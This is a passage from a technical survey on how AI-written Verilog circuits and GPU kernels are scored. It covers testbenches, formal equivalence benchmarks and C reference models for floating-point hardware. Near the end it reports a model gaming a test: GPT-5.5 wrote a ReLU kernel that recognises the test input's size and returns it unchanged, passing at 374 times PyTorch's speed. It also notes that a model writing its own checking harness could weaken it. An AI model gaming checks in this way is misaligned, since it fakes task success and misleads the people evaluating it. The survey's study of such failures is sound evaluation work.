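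A system can pass such a task by guessing the missing convention or remembering the published solution. It can also discover the requirement by trying different versions against the tests, for instance by adding a starting value to a register and finding that the mismatches disappear. The result passes because it fits the testbench, and an engineer with only the written description would have no reason to prefer it to the versions that failed.

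## Benchmarks scored by formal equivalence

Some benchmarks replace the testbench with an equivalence checker, which can find a counterexample even when only one input pair exposes the fault. Researchers can also turn thousands of existing circuits into tasks because nobody has to write tests for them. Still, *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review, describes pass@k on testbenches as the dominant measure of correctness.

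Scoring by proof introduces two problems. The reference fixes every detail of the circuit's behaviour, including details missing from the task description, so a reasonable design can fail. The tool may also be unable to decide whether a design is equivalent to the reference. If it proves a share p of the designs equivalent and leaves a share u undecided, the true share lies between p and p + u, but the published score is generally just p.

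### NotSoTiny

NotSoTiny takes its tasks from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many small open-source circuits on shared wafers. Ghorab and colleagues collected 1,572 projects from seven manufacturing rounds and merged each usable one into a single file. For each task, they removed the body of one module and asked the model to write it, with the rest of the project as context, so a project with five modules yields five tasks. After removing near-duplicates and tasks their checking script could not handle, they had 1,114 tasks. The samples average 118 lines, far more than VerilogEval's.

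The projects' own testbenches were almost useless for scoring, because 95–97% of the answers that compiled in trials with three models also passed. Ghorab and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the removed module in Yosys, using a miter and induction to a depth of 30.

| Model | Compiles | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 86.8% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% |
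| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (685B) | 77.7% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 (1,000B) | 76.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 3.5% |

If 96% of Qwen3-Coder's compiling answers passed their testbenches, it would score about 83% in simulation, compared with 23.4% by proof. Ghorab and colleagues call model size the strongest predictor of correctness. That holds across the whole table but not among the top four models, where one with 120 billion parameters did slightly better than one with a trillion.

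The team also examined why the testbenches missed so many errors. Median coverage, which combines the shares of lines, branches, conditions, signal changes and state transitions that a test exercises, was only about 67%. The median project had one assertion, a statement that compares an output with an expected value. Only about 26% of the testbenches had more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

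Counting assertions is a crude way to judge a test, since one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values. The share of compiling answers that pass is more informative, because a test that nearly all of them pass cannot separate good answers from bad ones, whatever its coverage.

Many of the failed answers were partly right. Yosys splits each comparison into partitions, and it proved an average of 66.8% of them equivalent for Qwen3-Coder. But this measure gives no extra weight to difficult logic, so a model can score well by getting the simple parts right.

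### What a failed proof means in NotSoTiny

The gap between 83% and 23% does not consist entirely of wrong designs. NotSoTiny's tasks have no written specification, so the model has to infer the missing module's behaviour from the code around it. Suppose the only trace of a module is this line:

```verilog
seg7 display(.value(count), .segments(uo_out[6:0]));
```

The names suggest a decoder that shows a number on a seven-segment display. They do not specify whether a 1 turns a segment on or off, whether the digit 6 has a bar at the top, or what the display shows for values above 9. Other code in the project may answer some of these questions. If it does not, a competent engineer could easily write a decoder that differs from the original, and the equivalence checker would reject it. A human reviewer or the project's testbench might rightly accept it. Ghorab and colleagues do not estimate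 how many failures are of this kind.

The selection of tasks also affects the score. Before accepting a task, the team ran the checking script on two copies of the reference, which cut the number of tasks from 3,062 to 1,114. A design is always equivalent to itself, so the other 1,948 tasks were rejected because of limits in the script, not faults in the circuits. The score therefore covers only the roughly one third of designs that the script can process.

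Even after this filter, the tool may fail to recognize a correct answer. Two copies of a circuit are the easiest pair to compare because every internal signal in one has a counterpart in the other. If a model writes a correct module with a different structure, such as a multiplier that adds its partial products in another order, the proof may fail. The answer would then count as wrong, because the score credits only proved equivalence.

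The induction check can also count incorrect modules as correct, because it can miss differences between circuits. Ghorab and colleagues warn, for instance, that it may treat different reset styles as equivalent. The true share of correct modules could therefore be higher or lower than 23.4%, but wrong answers must still account for much of the gap, because most of the testbenches check little.

Memorization is a smaller concern for NotSoTiny than for older benchmarks, though the evidence is indirect. Ghorab and colleagues measured the probability that 11 models from the second half of 2024 assigned to the least expected parts of each reference solution. NotSoTiny's solutions were less predictable to these models than RTLLM's, which suggests that fewer of them were in the training data. The four highest-scoring models in the table were not among those 11, but their scores don't show the steady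 decline from older to newer manufacturing rounds that one might expect if they had memorized the older projects. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, scored 18.0% on the oldest round, 19.2% on the newest, and as high as 28.6% in between.

Ghorab and colleagues tested only open models, the newest from 2025, and maintain a public leaderboard for new results. Scores on other Verilog benchmarks have risen quickly, so 23.4% is probably a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 would achieve.

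### VeriThoughts

A written description should reduce guesswork, but only if it is accurate. *VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab et al., 2025) introduced a dataset of more than 20,000 Verilog circuits, with descriptions written by a Gemini model that could see the code. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a new circuit from each description, and Yosys compared it with the original.

The team checked 50 of the mismatches by hand. In 33 of them (66%), the new circuit followed the description, but the description misrepresented the original. In eight, the description was right and the circuit was wrong, and in the other nine both were wrong. The team also checked 50 pairs that Yosys had matched and found no errors.

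In one mismatch, the original design resets a register at the next clock edge, whereas the description specifies a reset that takes effect immediately. DeepSeek-R1 correctly implemented the description, but the check fails because the outputs differ when the reset signal goes low between two clock edges.

Yubeaton and colleagues held out 291 descriptions for the benchmark and used the original circuits as references. Few of these descriptions seem to be flawed. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a pass@10 of 98.3%, so nearly all of them contain enough information for a model to reproduce the reference within ten attempts.

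These scores also show that using proofs does not necessarily make a benchmark harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.6% (pass@1) on VeriThoughts and 74.4% on VerilogEval-Human, which uses simulation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens on VeriThoughts but only 1,024 on VerilogEval, which may hurt models that reason at length. Even so, a high score under a stricter check may mean that the tasks are easy or that the descriptions closely follow the code.

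The check is also weaker than a full proof, because the published script sets every register to zero and searches only 50 time steps for a difference. It treats the clock as an ordinary input, so each rising edge takes two steps, one low and one high, and 50 steps cover only about 25 clock cycles.

One circuit in the dataset shows what the 50-step check can miss. It passes a stream of bits through two 256-bit shift registers, so an input bit takes more than 500 cycles to reach the output. The registers start at all zeros, so the output stays at 0 for all 50 steps, and a module that always outputs 0 would count as equivalent. DeepSeek-R1's version failed only because its registers were one bit long by default, which let input bits through almost at once.

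### RTL-BenchLS

*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe a circuit and then rebuild it from that description alone. This "round trip" avoids inaccurate third-party descriptions. The original design serves as the reference, so any circuit that the checker can process can be a task. Of the benchmark's 10,028 designs, 971 come from real hardware projects and 9,057 from collections that researchers assembled to train models. The team tested eight models on a representative sample of 420 designs.

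If descriptions could be any length, a model could pass by copying the code into them. The team therefore capped plain-language descriptions at the length of the original code, or at half that length, and used another language model to look for leaked code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best under the looser cap, rebuilding 23.1% of the circuits. It rebuilt 17.1% under the tighter cap.

In a typical failure, GPT-4o had to describe a 16-bit checksum circuit that updates its register by XORing feedback into bits 0, 5 and 12. It wrote only that certain bits used XOR, which was not enough to rebuild the circuit. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 listed the three positions and succeeded. Unlike in NotSoTiny, the missing information was in GPT-4o's input, but GPT-4o left it out of its description.

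Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 52.1% when it described the circuit as a Python program. This does not prove that models reason better in Python, because a program is close to a translation of the circuit and the team did not enforce a length limit for it. The rebuilt circuits were also correct more often than the Python programs, so models must sometimes have filled in or corrected details when they turned the programs back into Verilog.

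Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% on the same round trip with VerilogEval's circuits. Since the task did not change, the drop to 23.1% on RTL-BenchLS comes from the designs. Larger designs are harder for models to describe and rebuild, but they can also be harder for the checker, and the scores do not separate these effects.

In a second task, the model describes a hidden part of a design and then has to restore it from that description and the surrounding code. The eight models scored between 21.9% and 28.2%, too close together for a meaningful ranking on 420 designs. One of the hidden parts computes the overflow flag of an 8-bit unit that both adds and subtracts. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 supplied the textbook formula for signed addition. In this case the proof failed because of a real bug, since that formula gives wrong results for subtraction. For example, it misses the overflow in 127 − (−1), whose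 result, 128, does not fit in a signed 8-bit number.

The third task uses 108 real bug reports from hardware projects. The model receives the report and the faulty code, and its repair has to be equivalent to the maintainer's. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, achieved this for 12.0% of the bugs. An equivalent repair can be written differently. In one case from the Ibex processor, LLaMA 3.3 rewrote an address mask instead of changing a single index, and its version passed. But a bug report usually describes a symptom, and there may be several acceptable ways to remove it that differ in behaviour elsewhere. The maintainers' fixes added an average of 42 lines and removed 29, so they could involve many choices that the report does not specify. The share of repairs that would have satisfied the person who reported the bug may therefore be higher than 12.0%.

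### Scoring checks that end without an answer

The rule for inconclusive checks matters most when many answers reach the checker and the designs are hard to compare. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts a design as failed if the tool cannot establish equivalence, reports an error or runs out of time. The researchers tested nine models, using as references ten designs, including encryption circuits, a serial port and a small processor, from the open hardware collection OpenCores. Each model had up to three attempts and received a short diagnosis after a failure.

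Of the 90 combinations of model and design, 17 passed, including seven from Claude and three from DeepSeek. Of the 73 failures, 69 had the wrong ports, did not compile, could not be assembled into a complete design or contained unfinished logic. The other four failed or were inconclusive at the equivalence stage, so the timeout rule can have lowered the number of passes by at most four. The results come from one run per combination, and Susan and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen these public designs in training.

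RTL-BenchLS also counts only proved equivalence as a pass. Wang and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds of design error, such as wrong arithmetic or wrong timing, but have no category for inconclusive checks. A correct circuit that was too hard to verify could therefore appear in the results as a model's mistake.

FormalEval uses sequential equivalence checking to compare generated code with a reference implementation. Zheng and colleagues report that the result is either a proof or a counterexample, but they do not explain what happens when the tool produces neither.

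| Benchmark | Reference | Checker | Inconclusive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotSoTiny | The module removed from the project | Yosys, induction depth 30 | No credit |
| VeriThoughts | The original Verilog | Yosys, 50 steps from an all-zero start | No stated rule |
| FormalEval | A reference implementation | Sequential equivalence checker | No rule in the survey's account |
| RTL-BenchLS | The original design or the maintainer's fix | Cadence Conformal and JasperGold | Failure |
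| GRADE-RTL | An OpenCores design | Yosys | Failure |

Counting undecided checks as failures is the cautious choice for an engineer who wants to use the circuit, since nobody has shown that it is correct. It is less suitable for comparing models, because a model that writes correct but unusual circuits may score lower than one that imitates common code. Reporting the number of undecided checks separately would serve both purposes.

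A benchmark can also combine simulation with equivalence checking. ChipVerilog, one of the benchmarks in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), accepts a design only if it passes both a testbench and an equivalence check. If the equivalence proof is complete and the reference also passes the testbench, the testbench adds nothing. But simulation can catch faults that the checker misses when the proof is bounded or covers little of the first cycles after reset.

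### Equivalence as a training signal

Developers can also use agreement with a reference to choose training data. Wang and colleagues note that this was done with round trips for CodeV-R1, a model specialized in Verilog. In a round trip, developers have a model describe a circuit and rebuild it from the description, then keep the example only if the result matches the original. A match is good evidence that the description is accurate, but if the circuits differ, the error could be in either step.

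Yubeaton and colleagues tested how much such a filter helps by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several sets of about 10,000 examples. Each example contained a description, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and a circuit as the target answer.

| Training examples | Target answer | VeriThoughts (pass@1) | VerilogEval-Human (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits matched | Original circuit | 75.5% | 34.6% |
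| Circuits did not match | Original circuit | 51.0% | 37.2% |
| Circuits did not match | DeepSeek-R1's circuit | 82.8% | 37.3% |

Training on matched examples raised the VeriThoughts score by 24.5 points over training on mismatched ones, which the filter rejects. But the mismatched examples gave the best result of all once DeepSeek-R1's circuit replaced the original as the target. A plausible reason is that in about two thirds of the mismatches in the hand-checked sample, DeepSeek-R1's circuit correctly implemented an inaccurate description. The filter therefore discarded many examples whose description and code would have matched with DeepSeek-R1's circuit as the target.

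The score in the second row is probably also low because DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to its own circuit but was paired with the original one, which taught the model to reason towards one answer and then give another. Without the reasoning, training on mismatched examples instead of matched ones lowered the score by only 4.1 points. The mismatched circuits were also longer, around 50 lines compared with 24, and more of them had memory, which may have made them better training material. On VerilogEval, the filter made little difference.

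Gains from training for one kind of benchmark may not carry over to other styles of prompt. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on VeriThoughts and VerilogEval v2 with several prompt styles. Gemini 3 Pro's pass@10 changed by at most about three points. The two models trained on VeriThoughts data lost between 17 and 39 points on VeriThoughts when the prompt asked for structured output, explicit reasoning or a rewritten specification. Their training had made them good at answering plain requests for Verilog, but apparently worse at following other instructions.

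Proofs can also supply labels for a model that predicts equivalence. For DeepRTL2, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite circuits and used Yosys to determine which versions still behaved the same. Zheng and colleagues report that the trained model classified pairs with 68.1% accuracy. That may be accurate enough for deciding which pairs to check first, but not for accepting a circuit. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses the checker more directly. It compares designs with software reference models and returns each counterexample to the model that generated the design, so that it can make repairs.

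### Agreement without a reference

Projects often start without a reference design to compare against. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a four-step method to compare the models' designs with each other.

1. Four models from different developers each write five designs from the same specification.
2. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, compares the designs in pairs.
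3. The method places two designs in the same group if the tool proves them equivalent, either directly or through a chain of other designs. An inconclusive check adds no link.
4. The specification receives a score from one to four, which is the number of models with a design in the largest group.

An undecided check can therefore split a group and lower the score, but it cannot put two different circuits in the same group. Because of this caution, the method accepts fewer designs.

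The team started with a CVDP set of 78 tasks and excluded eight, mainly because of tool problems or too few usable designs. They then tested the largest group of designs for each remaining task with CVDP's own testbenches. All four models agreed on 19 of the 70 tasks, and the largest group passed on 18 of those. Without any requirement for agreement, the largest group passed on 44 of the 70 tasks (63%).

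Alvanaki and colleagues describe the number of agreeing models as a calibrated signal, meaning that more agreement goes with fewer errors. But their totals are cumulative, and separating them gives a less regular pattern.

| Models in the largest group | Specifications | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 11 | 9 |
| One | 36 | 15 |

The specifications on which all four models agree are clearly a safer set. The numbers for two and three models are too small to show that agreement among three is better than agreement among two. Even for agreement among four, the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to 99%. The 19 specifications may also be easier ones, on which any single model would have done well.

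Proof does improve on the alternatives the team tried. They grouped the same designs by how they behaved in model-written testbenches. Among the groups containing designs from all four models, 84% were correct with tests from Gemini or GPT-OSS and 43% with tests from Claude. For one data encoder, four faulty designs ended up in the same group as 16 good ones because none of Claude's test inputs exposed the difference. Asking a model to judge the code was also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted 10.5% of the faulty designs from Qwen and 47.9% of those from GPT-OSS.

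An equivalence proof shows that the designs in a group compute the same function, so their agreement cannot be an accident of weak tests. That function may still not be the one the specification requires. If four models are asked for "an 8-bit adder" and all of them drop the carry, their designs are provably equivalent, but all four are wrong if the customer needed a ninth output bit.

Alvanaki and colleagues argue that independently trained models are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is reasonable for coding slips, since there are many ways to get a state machine wrong and two models will rarely make the same error. But an unclear specification often has only two plausible readings. Suppose each of four models independently follows the intended reading with probability 0.6 and makes no other errors. All four are correct with probability 0.6^4 ≈ 0.13 and incorrect with probability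 0.4^4 ≈ 0.026, so about one in six unanimous groups would be wrong.

Real models learn from much of the same public code and pick up the same conventions, so they are not fully independent. If all four produce designs in which a reset takes effect immediately, those designs will match whether or not the specification's author meant that. More samples or a stronger checker would not help, since the designs already match. Someone has to compare the shared behaviour with what the author wanted.

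## Floating-point hardware checked against a C model

Floating-point arithmetic is specified more clearly than most hardware. Once the rounding mode is fixed, the IEEE 754 standard defines the exact bits of almost every result, and Berkeley SoftFloat implements the standard in C. *FormalRTL* uses C code of this kind as the reference for AI-written circuits. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Southeast University and Huawei, tested the method on half-precision arithmetic and on HiFloat8, an 8-bit format that Huawei designed for AI chips.

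### Rounding and subnormal numbers

A half-precision number has a sign bit s, a five-bit exponent field e and a ten-bit fraction f. Its value is usually

(−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + f/1024).

Neighbouring numbers are 1/1024 apart between 1 and 2, 1/512 apart between 2 and 4, and so on.

The exact product of two such numbers usually falls between two neighbouring ones. The standard's default rule rounds it to the nearer neighbour, or to the one with an even fraction if both are equally near. For example, 1.5 × (1 + 3/1024) is exactly 1 + 516.5/1024, halfway between the fractions 516 and 517. The correct result has the fraction 516, but a circuit that always rounds halves up returns 517.

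An exponent field of zero marks a subnormal number, whose value is f × 2^−24, apart from the sign. Subnormals fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number, 2^−14, in equal steps. They complicate the circuit because the leading 1 can be anywhere in the fraction and has to be found before multiplying. The circuit also has to shift a very small result into position before rounding. Suppose the exact product is slightly less than 1.5 × 2^−24, so the correct result is 1 × 2^−24. A circuit that first rounds to the usual 11 significant bits may get exactly 1.5 × 2^−24, which it then rounds to 2 × 2^−24.

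An exponent field of all ones marks an infinity or a NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as infinity times zero.

### From a C function to a circuit

Hauser's *f16 mul*, the SoftFloat function for half-precision multiplication, works as follows.

1. Split both operands into sign, exponent and fraction.
2. If either operand is infinite or a NaN, return the appropriate special value.
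3. Return zero if either operand is zero. If an operand is subnormal, shift its fraction until the leading 1 is in the usual place, and lower the exponent to match.
4. Add the exponents, subtract 15, and multiply the two 11-bit significands (the fractions with their leading 1s). Keep the top 16 bits of the shifted product, and set the lowest of these to 1 if any discarded bit was 1.
5. Pass the sign, exponent and product to a rounding function.

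The extra 1 in step 4 is called a sticky bit. It indicates that the exact product was slightly larger than the bits passed to the rounding function, so the function does not round a value just above a tie as if it were a tie.

The rounding function, Hauser's *s roundPackToF16*, receives four bits more than it will keep. In the default mode, two lines do most of the work:

```c
sig = (sig + roundIncrement)>>4;
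sig &= ~(uint_fast16_t) (! (roundBits ^ 8) & roundNearEven);
```

The first line adds half a unit and drops the four extra bits. The second clears the last remaining bit if there was a tie. In the example above, the exact significand is 1540.5 (1024 for the leading 1, plus 516.5). The first line gives 1541, and the second changes it to 1540.

*FormalRTL* first uses the C compiler Clang to find which functions call which. `f16_mul` depends on six others, including one that normalizes subnormals and one that rounds. GPT-4.1 then rewrites the overall specification as a short specification for each function. Work proceeds from the bottom up, so GPT-5 can use verified Verilog for all six when it writes the multiplier.

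For each function, GPT-5 writes a Verilog module and a harness, which is a short C program that links the module to the C function. The checker is hw-cbmc, an academic tool. As CPROVER's *Hardware and Software Equivalence and Co-Verification* explains, the C program can read the circuit's signals as variables and advances the clock by calling `next_timeframe()`. The core of a harness for a multiplier that takes two cycles might look like this:

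```c
unsigned short a, b;      /* any 16-bit values */
top.a = a;  top.b = b;
set_inputs();
next_timeframe();
next_timeframe();
assert(top.y == f16_mul(a, b));
```

The tool unwinds the C program and the circuit into a single formula. *Behavioral Consistency of C and Verilog Programs Using Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and Yorav, 2003) introduced this method. A SAT solver then searches for values of `a` and `b` that make the assertion false. If GPT-5's rounding module left out the second line above, the solver could find the operands 1.5 and 1 + 3/1024.

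The raw counterexample lists many signals, so a small program reduces it to the faulty function and the signals that disagree. GPT-4.1 proposes a patch, and the tool checks the module again. GPT-5 takes over if the problem remains after five attempts, and the run counts as a failure after 20.

### Success rates for modules and whole designs

The team ran the process 20 times for each module. These are some of the results:

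| Module | Task | Passed first check | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `normSubnormalF16` | Normalize a subnormal | 30% | 95% |
| `roundPackToF16` | Round and assemble the result | 50% | 100% |
| `f16_mul` | Multiply | 15% | 95% |
| `addMagsF16` | Add two magnitudes | 35% | 85% |
| `subMagsF16` | Subtract two magnitudes | 5% | 95% |
| `f16_add` | Add, using the two modules above | 65% | 100% |
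| `hifloat8_add` | Add, combinational | 70% | 100% |
| `hifloat8_add` | Add, sequential | 20% | 70% |
| `hifloat8_mul` | Multiply, sequential | 60% | 80% |

With 20 runs, one run changes the result by five percentage points, and a result of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably pass the first check more often.

Timing was harder to get right than arithmetic. The two HiFloat8 adders compute the same function, but the sequential one must deliver its result after a set number of clock cycles. Its final success rate was 30 percentage points lower.

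A whole design works only if all its modules do, so *FormalRTL* defines a design's success rate as the product of its modules' rates. In the multiplier, every module reached 100% except `normSubnormalF16` and `f16_mul` itself, which each reached 95%, so the design's rate is about 90%. The adder's rate is about 81%, because `f16_add` passes easily but relies on `addMagsF16` and `subMagsF16`. Multiplying the rates at which the multiplier's seven modules passed their first check gives about 0.2%, so almost no complete multiplier would have been right without repair. A team that reran a failed module and kept the others would do better than the 90% and 81% figures suggest.

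To test whether splitting up the design helps, the researchers had the models write each design as a whole, with the C code included as plain text and the same checker and repair steps. This took fewer repairs on a small rounding function but never succeeded on `f16_add`, which takes about 1,130 lines of Verilog. The comparison somewhat favours *FormalRTL*, which could use up to 20 repairs on every module, while the whole-design runs had to stop after 30 in total. That limit is close to *FormalRTL*'s average total for the adder, but a few of the whole-design runs might have succeeded with more attempts.

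Counterexamples also made a large difference. Without them, the success rate on `normalize`, a HiFloat8 module, fell from 95% to 55%. It fell to 80% without the program that locates syntax errors, and to 90%, a difference of one run, without the program that simplifies counterexamples.

### What the check takes on trust

GPT-5 writes both the circuit and the harness that checks it. A faulty circuit could pass if, for example, the harness compared only some of the output bits or excluded subnormal inputs by assumption. *FormalRTL* guards against this by including examples of correct harnesses in the prompt. An engineer could also read the harness, which is much shorter than the circuit, or use mutation testing, planting faults in a verified circuit to see whether the harness catches them.

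Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, planted eight faults in a single-precision adder while verifying it at the chipmaker Infineon. Their properties detected all eight, including a broken rounding rule and a miscalculated sticky bit. When they compared the adder with a second design, some mismatches came from real bugs in the adder. Others came from how the two designs were linked, and disappeared once the team required both to receive the same exponents.

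The harness also sets the number of clock cycles. If it supplies one pair of operands and waits for the result, as in the example above, it checks every pair, but only one operation at a time. A pipelined multiplier accepts new operands before the previous result is ready. If the second pair overwrites an intermediate value that belongs to the first, this harness will not detect the error.

SoftFloat is also only one interpretation of the standard. *Berkeley SoftFloat Release 3e* (Hauser, 2018) explains that IEEE 754 gives implementers some freedom, particularly over NaNs, so the library includes separate versions for Intel and ARM processors. A circuit that matches one version may not match the other. SoftFloat also records exceptions such as overflow in a global variable, so a harness that compares only the returned numbers does not check them. The square-root bugs in earlier releases are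 not a concern here because, according to Hauser, they affected only the 64-, 80- and 128-bit formats, where they gave wrong results a few times in a billion.

#### A reference for HiFloat8

HiFloat8 has no equivalent of SoftFloat, so the *FormalRTL* team wrote the C code for addition and multiplication themselves. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the encoding and describes how to round numbers from wider formats. HiFloat8 is more precise near 1 than at the extremes. The conversion formula in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) uses three fraction bits for exponents from −3 to 3, two up to ±7, one up to ±15 and none beyond that.

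Luo and colleagues defined HiFloat8 arithmetic by analogy with IEEE 754, with some differences. For instance, HiFloat8 has a single zero instead of a positive and a negative one, and it rounds ties away from zero. The next representable number after 16 is 20, so the sum 16 + 2 is a tie, which HiFloat8 rounds to 20 and the IEEE default rounds to 16. A result that is too large can become either infinity or the largest finite number, depending on the option chosen.

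A proof against this C code therefore shows that the circuit does what the team intended, which may not be what Huawei's chips do. Checking the C code against a second, independently written reference would be an easy safeguard, since there are only 65,536 pairs of operands to compare.

### C models in industry

Chipmakers have good reason to check arithmetic against an independent definition. The Pentium's division circuit looked up quotient digits in a table with missing entries. Intel said a script error had left out five entries. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake in the table's definition left out 16, though only five of them could cause wrong results. If so, checking the circuit against a C model would have caught the bug only if the model defined division independently of the table.

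Engineers at Intel and AMD have used theorem provers to check floating-point hardware against mathematical definitions. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (Zhao, 2026) cites Harrison's proofs about division and other functions for Intel and Russinoff's proofs about arithmetic units at AMD. Checking hardware against a C model is more automatic than theorem proving, and commercial tools for it include Synopsys's Hector and Cadence's Jasper C Apps.

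Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016), in *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*, applied hw-cbmc to part of an ARM graphics processor. They first compared ARM's C model with an IEEE 754 model equivalent to SoftFloat, which took 26 minutes for single-precision addition. They then compared the Verilog with ARM's C model, which took 41 seconds. The second step revealed a bug in the minimum and maximum operations when both inputs were NaNs. The HiFloat8 experiment has no equivalent of the first step, which checked the reference itself.

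Mohanty and colleagues object to C models because software and hardware execute differently and someone has to maintain the extra model. They instead used a second SystemVerilog adder as the reference and proved two handwritten properties in 0.07 seconds. Their reference follows the same steps as the adder they were checking, so both could contain the same mistake in the method. Their theorem also covers only normal numbers, not subnormals.

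Language models also wrote properties. With the reference design, GPT-5 wrote 15, one of which failed. After expert feedback, it produced a set of three that matched the handwritten pair's coverage of 98.4% on the tool's measure. Without a reference design, GPT-5 reached 92.3% with 21 properties and expert help, and the three other models reached between 67% and 79%. The reference made the models' task much easier because a property stating that the two outputs are equal replaces a long list of facts about rounding.

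### Multipliers too wide for a solver

Multiplication limits what this method can prove. A circuit combines 121 one-bit products to multiply two 11-bit significands, and 576 to multiply the 24-bit significands of single precision. Zhao reports that three solvers stalled on single-precision multiplication, although they could prove addition correct for all 2^64 pairs of operands.

A team can simulate all 2^32 pairs of operands for half-precision multiplication, so the *FormalRTL* designs are small enough to check without a solver, at least when each operation is checked separately. The solver still helps by returning counterexamples for repair. Exhaustive simulation is impossible in single precision. There, the solver can replace simulation for addition, but it needs further help to do so for multiplication.

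Zhao avoids this by proving multiplication correct in Lean. The proof treats the array of one-bit products as a single multiplication of whole numbers, then shows that the circuit rounds the result correctly. It also covers the fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c with a single rounding. The Lean development is about 9,000 lines long, but its specification is three short definitions: the value of a bit pattern, the exact value of a × b + c, and what it means to be the nearest representable number. The specification is far easier to review than a C library, although it covers only one rounding mode and no exception flags.

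Zhao built these operations for ARCH, a language meant for language models to write. A model can use the verified multiplier as a built-in operation instead of designing its own, so the multiplier doesn't need an equivalence check. A 16-bit version of fused multiply-add rounds first to single precision and then to 16 bits. The proofs showed that the second rounding changes the last bit for a small share of inputs, contrary to an earlier argument that it was harmless.

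Algebra can also automate more of the check. *RTLREX* (2026), a system in which a language model reconstructs RTL from a network of gates, uses algebra to check circuits with many multiplications. For example, a half adder has the outputs s = a XOR b and c = a AND b. For bits, these equal a + b − 2ab and ab, so 2c + s simplifies to a + b. A program can make such substitutions throughout a multiplier and subtract the intended product from the result. If the difference reduces to zero, the circuit is correct.

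### Size and speed

A verified circuit may still be too large or slow. *FormalRTL* compares two of its multipliers with engineers' versions:

| Design | Area, model | Area, engineer | Delay, model | Delay, engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f16_mul` | 1,629 μm² | 1,343 μm² | 3.54 ns | 2.50 ns |
| `hifloat8_mul` | 1,015 μm² | 743 μm² | 3.29 ns | 1.78 ns |

The half-precision multiplier is 21% larger than the engineers' version and takes 42% longer, while the HiFloat8 multiplier takes 85% longer. The team attributes this to its focus on correctness. The C code may also contribute, because SoftFloat performs its steps one after another. That suits a processor, but a hardware designer would try to do some of the steps in parallel. A circuit with one module per C function is likely to keep SoftFloat's order.

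Language models can reduce a circuit's area or delay when given that goal. In *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 improved a half-precision multiplier in combination with conventional optimization tools. The smallest design had 34% less area than the original, and the fastest, a different design, had 38% less delay. Each candidate had to pass tests on about 18.9 million input pairs, and the team then simulated every design on the final list with all 2^32 pairs. Verification for the whole project took 10.3 core-hours and cost about 41 cents.

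Arnold and colleagues could not do this for larger circuits. They tested versions of a single-precision adder on 16 million pairs during the search and used an equivalence checker on the best ones afterwards. For two circuits with 32-bit multipliers, they relied on a million test vectors instead of a proof.

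## Floating-point GPU code checked by proof

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in large neural networks. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Thousands of threads run the kernel at once, each usually computing a small part of the output. Most kernels for NVIDIA's chips are written in CUDA, an extension of C++. Researchers more often write in PyTorch, a Python library that supplies tuned kernels for common operations. A PyTorch program can therefore serve as the reference for a new kernel, much as C functions did for the circuits in *FormalRTL*.

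Parallel threads can cause data races, which a single-threaded C function cannot have. In a data race, two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) reports one in a kernel that GPT-4.1 wrote to process numbers in groups of four. If the input's length is not a multiple of four, threads from several blocks write to the same leftover elements. The kernel compiled and passed repeated tests despite the race.

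### Why tests fall short

*KernelBench* (2025) is the best-known benchmark of model-written kernels. It has 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. The model writes a kernel for each program, and the benchmark compares the kernel's outputs with PyTorch's on random inputs. In the first evaluation, the models' kernels ran faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

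The outputs only have to agree within a tolerance, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which the terms are added. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, since the 1 disappears in rounding, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. Parallel kernels routinely reorder sums to divide the work among threads.

The usual test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels that exploit this. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the same dimensions as the test input and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed, running at 374 times PyTorch's speed. It computes ReLU correctly for inputs of any other size, so testing it on other sizes would not have revealed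 the trick.

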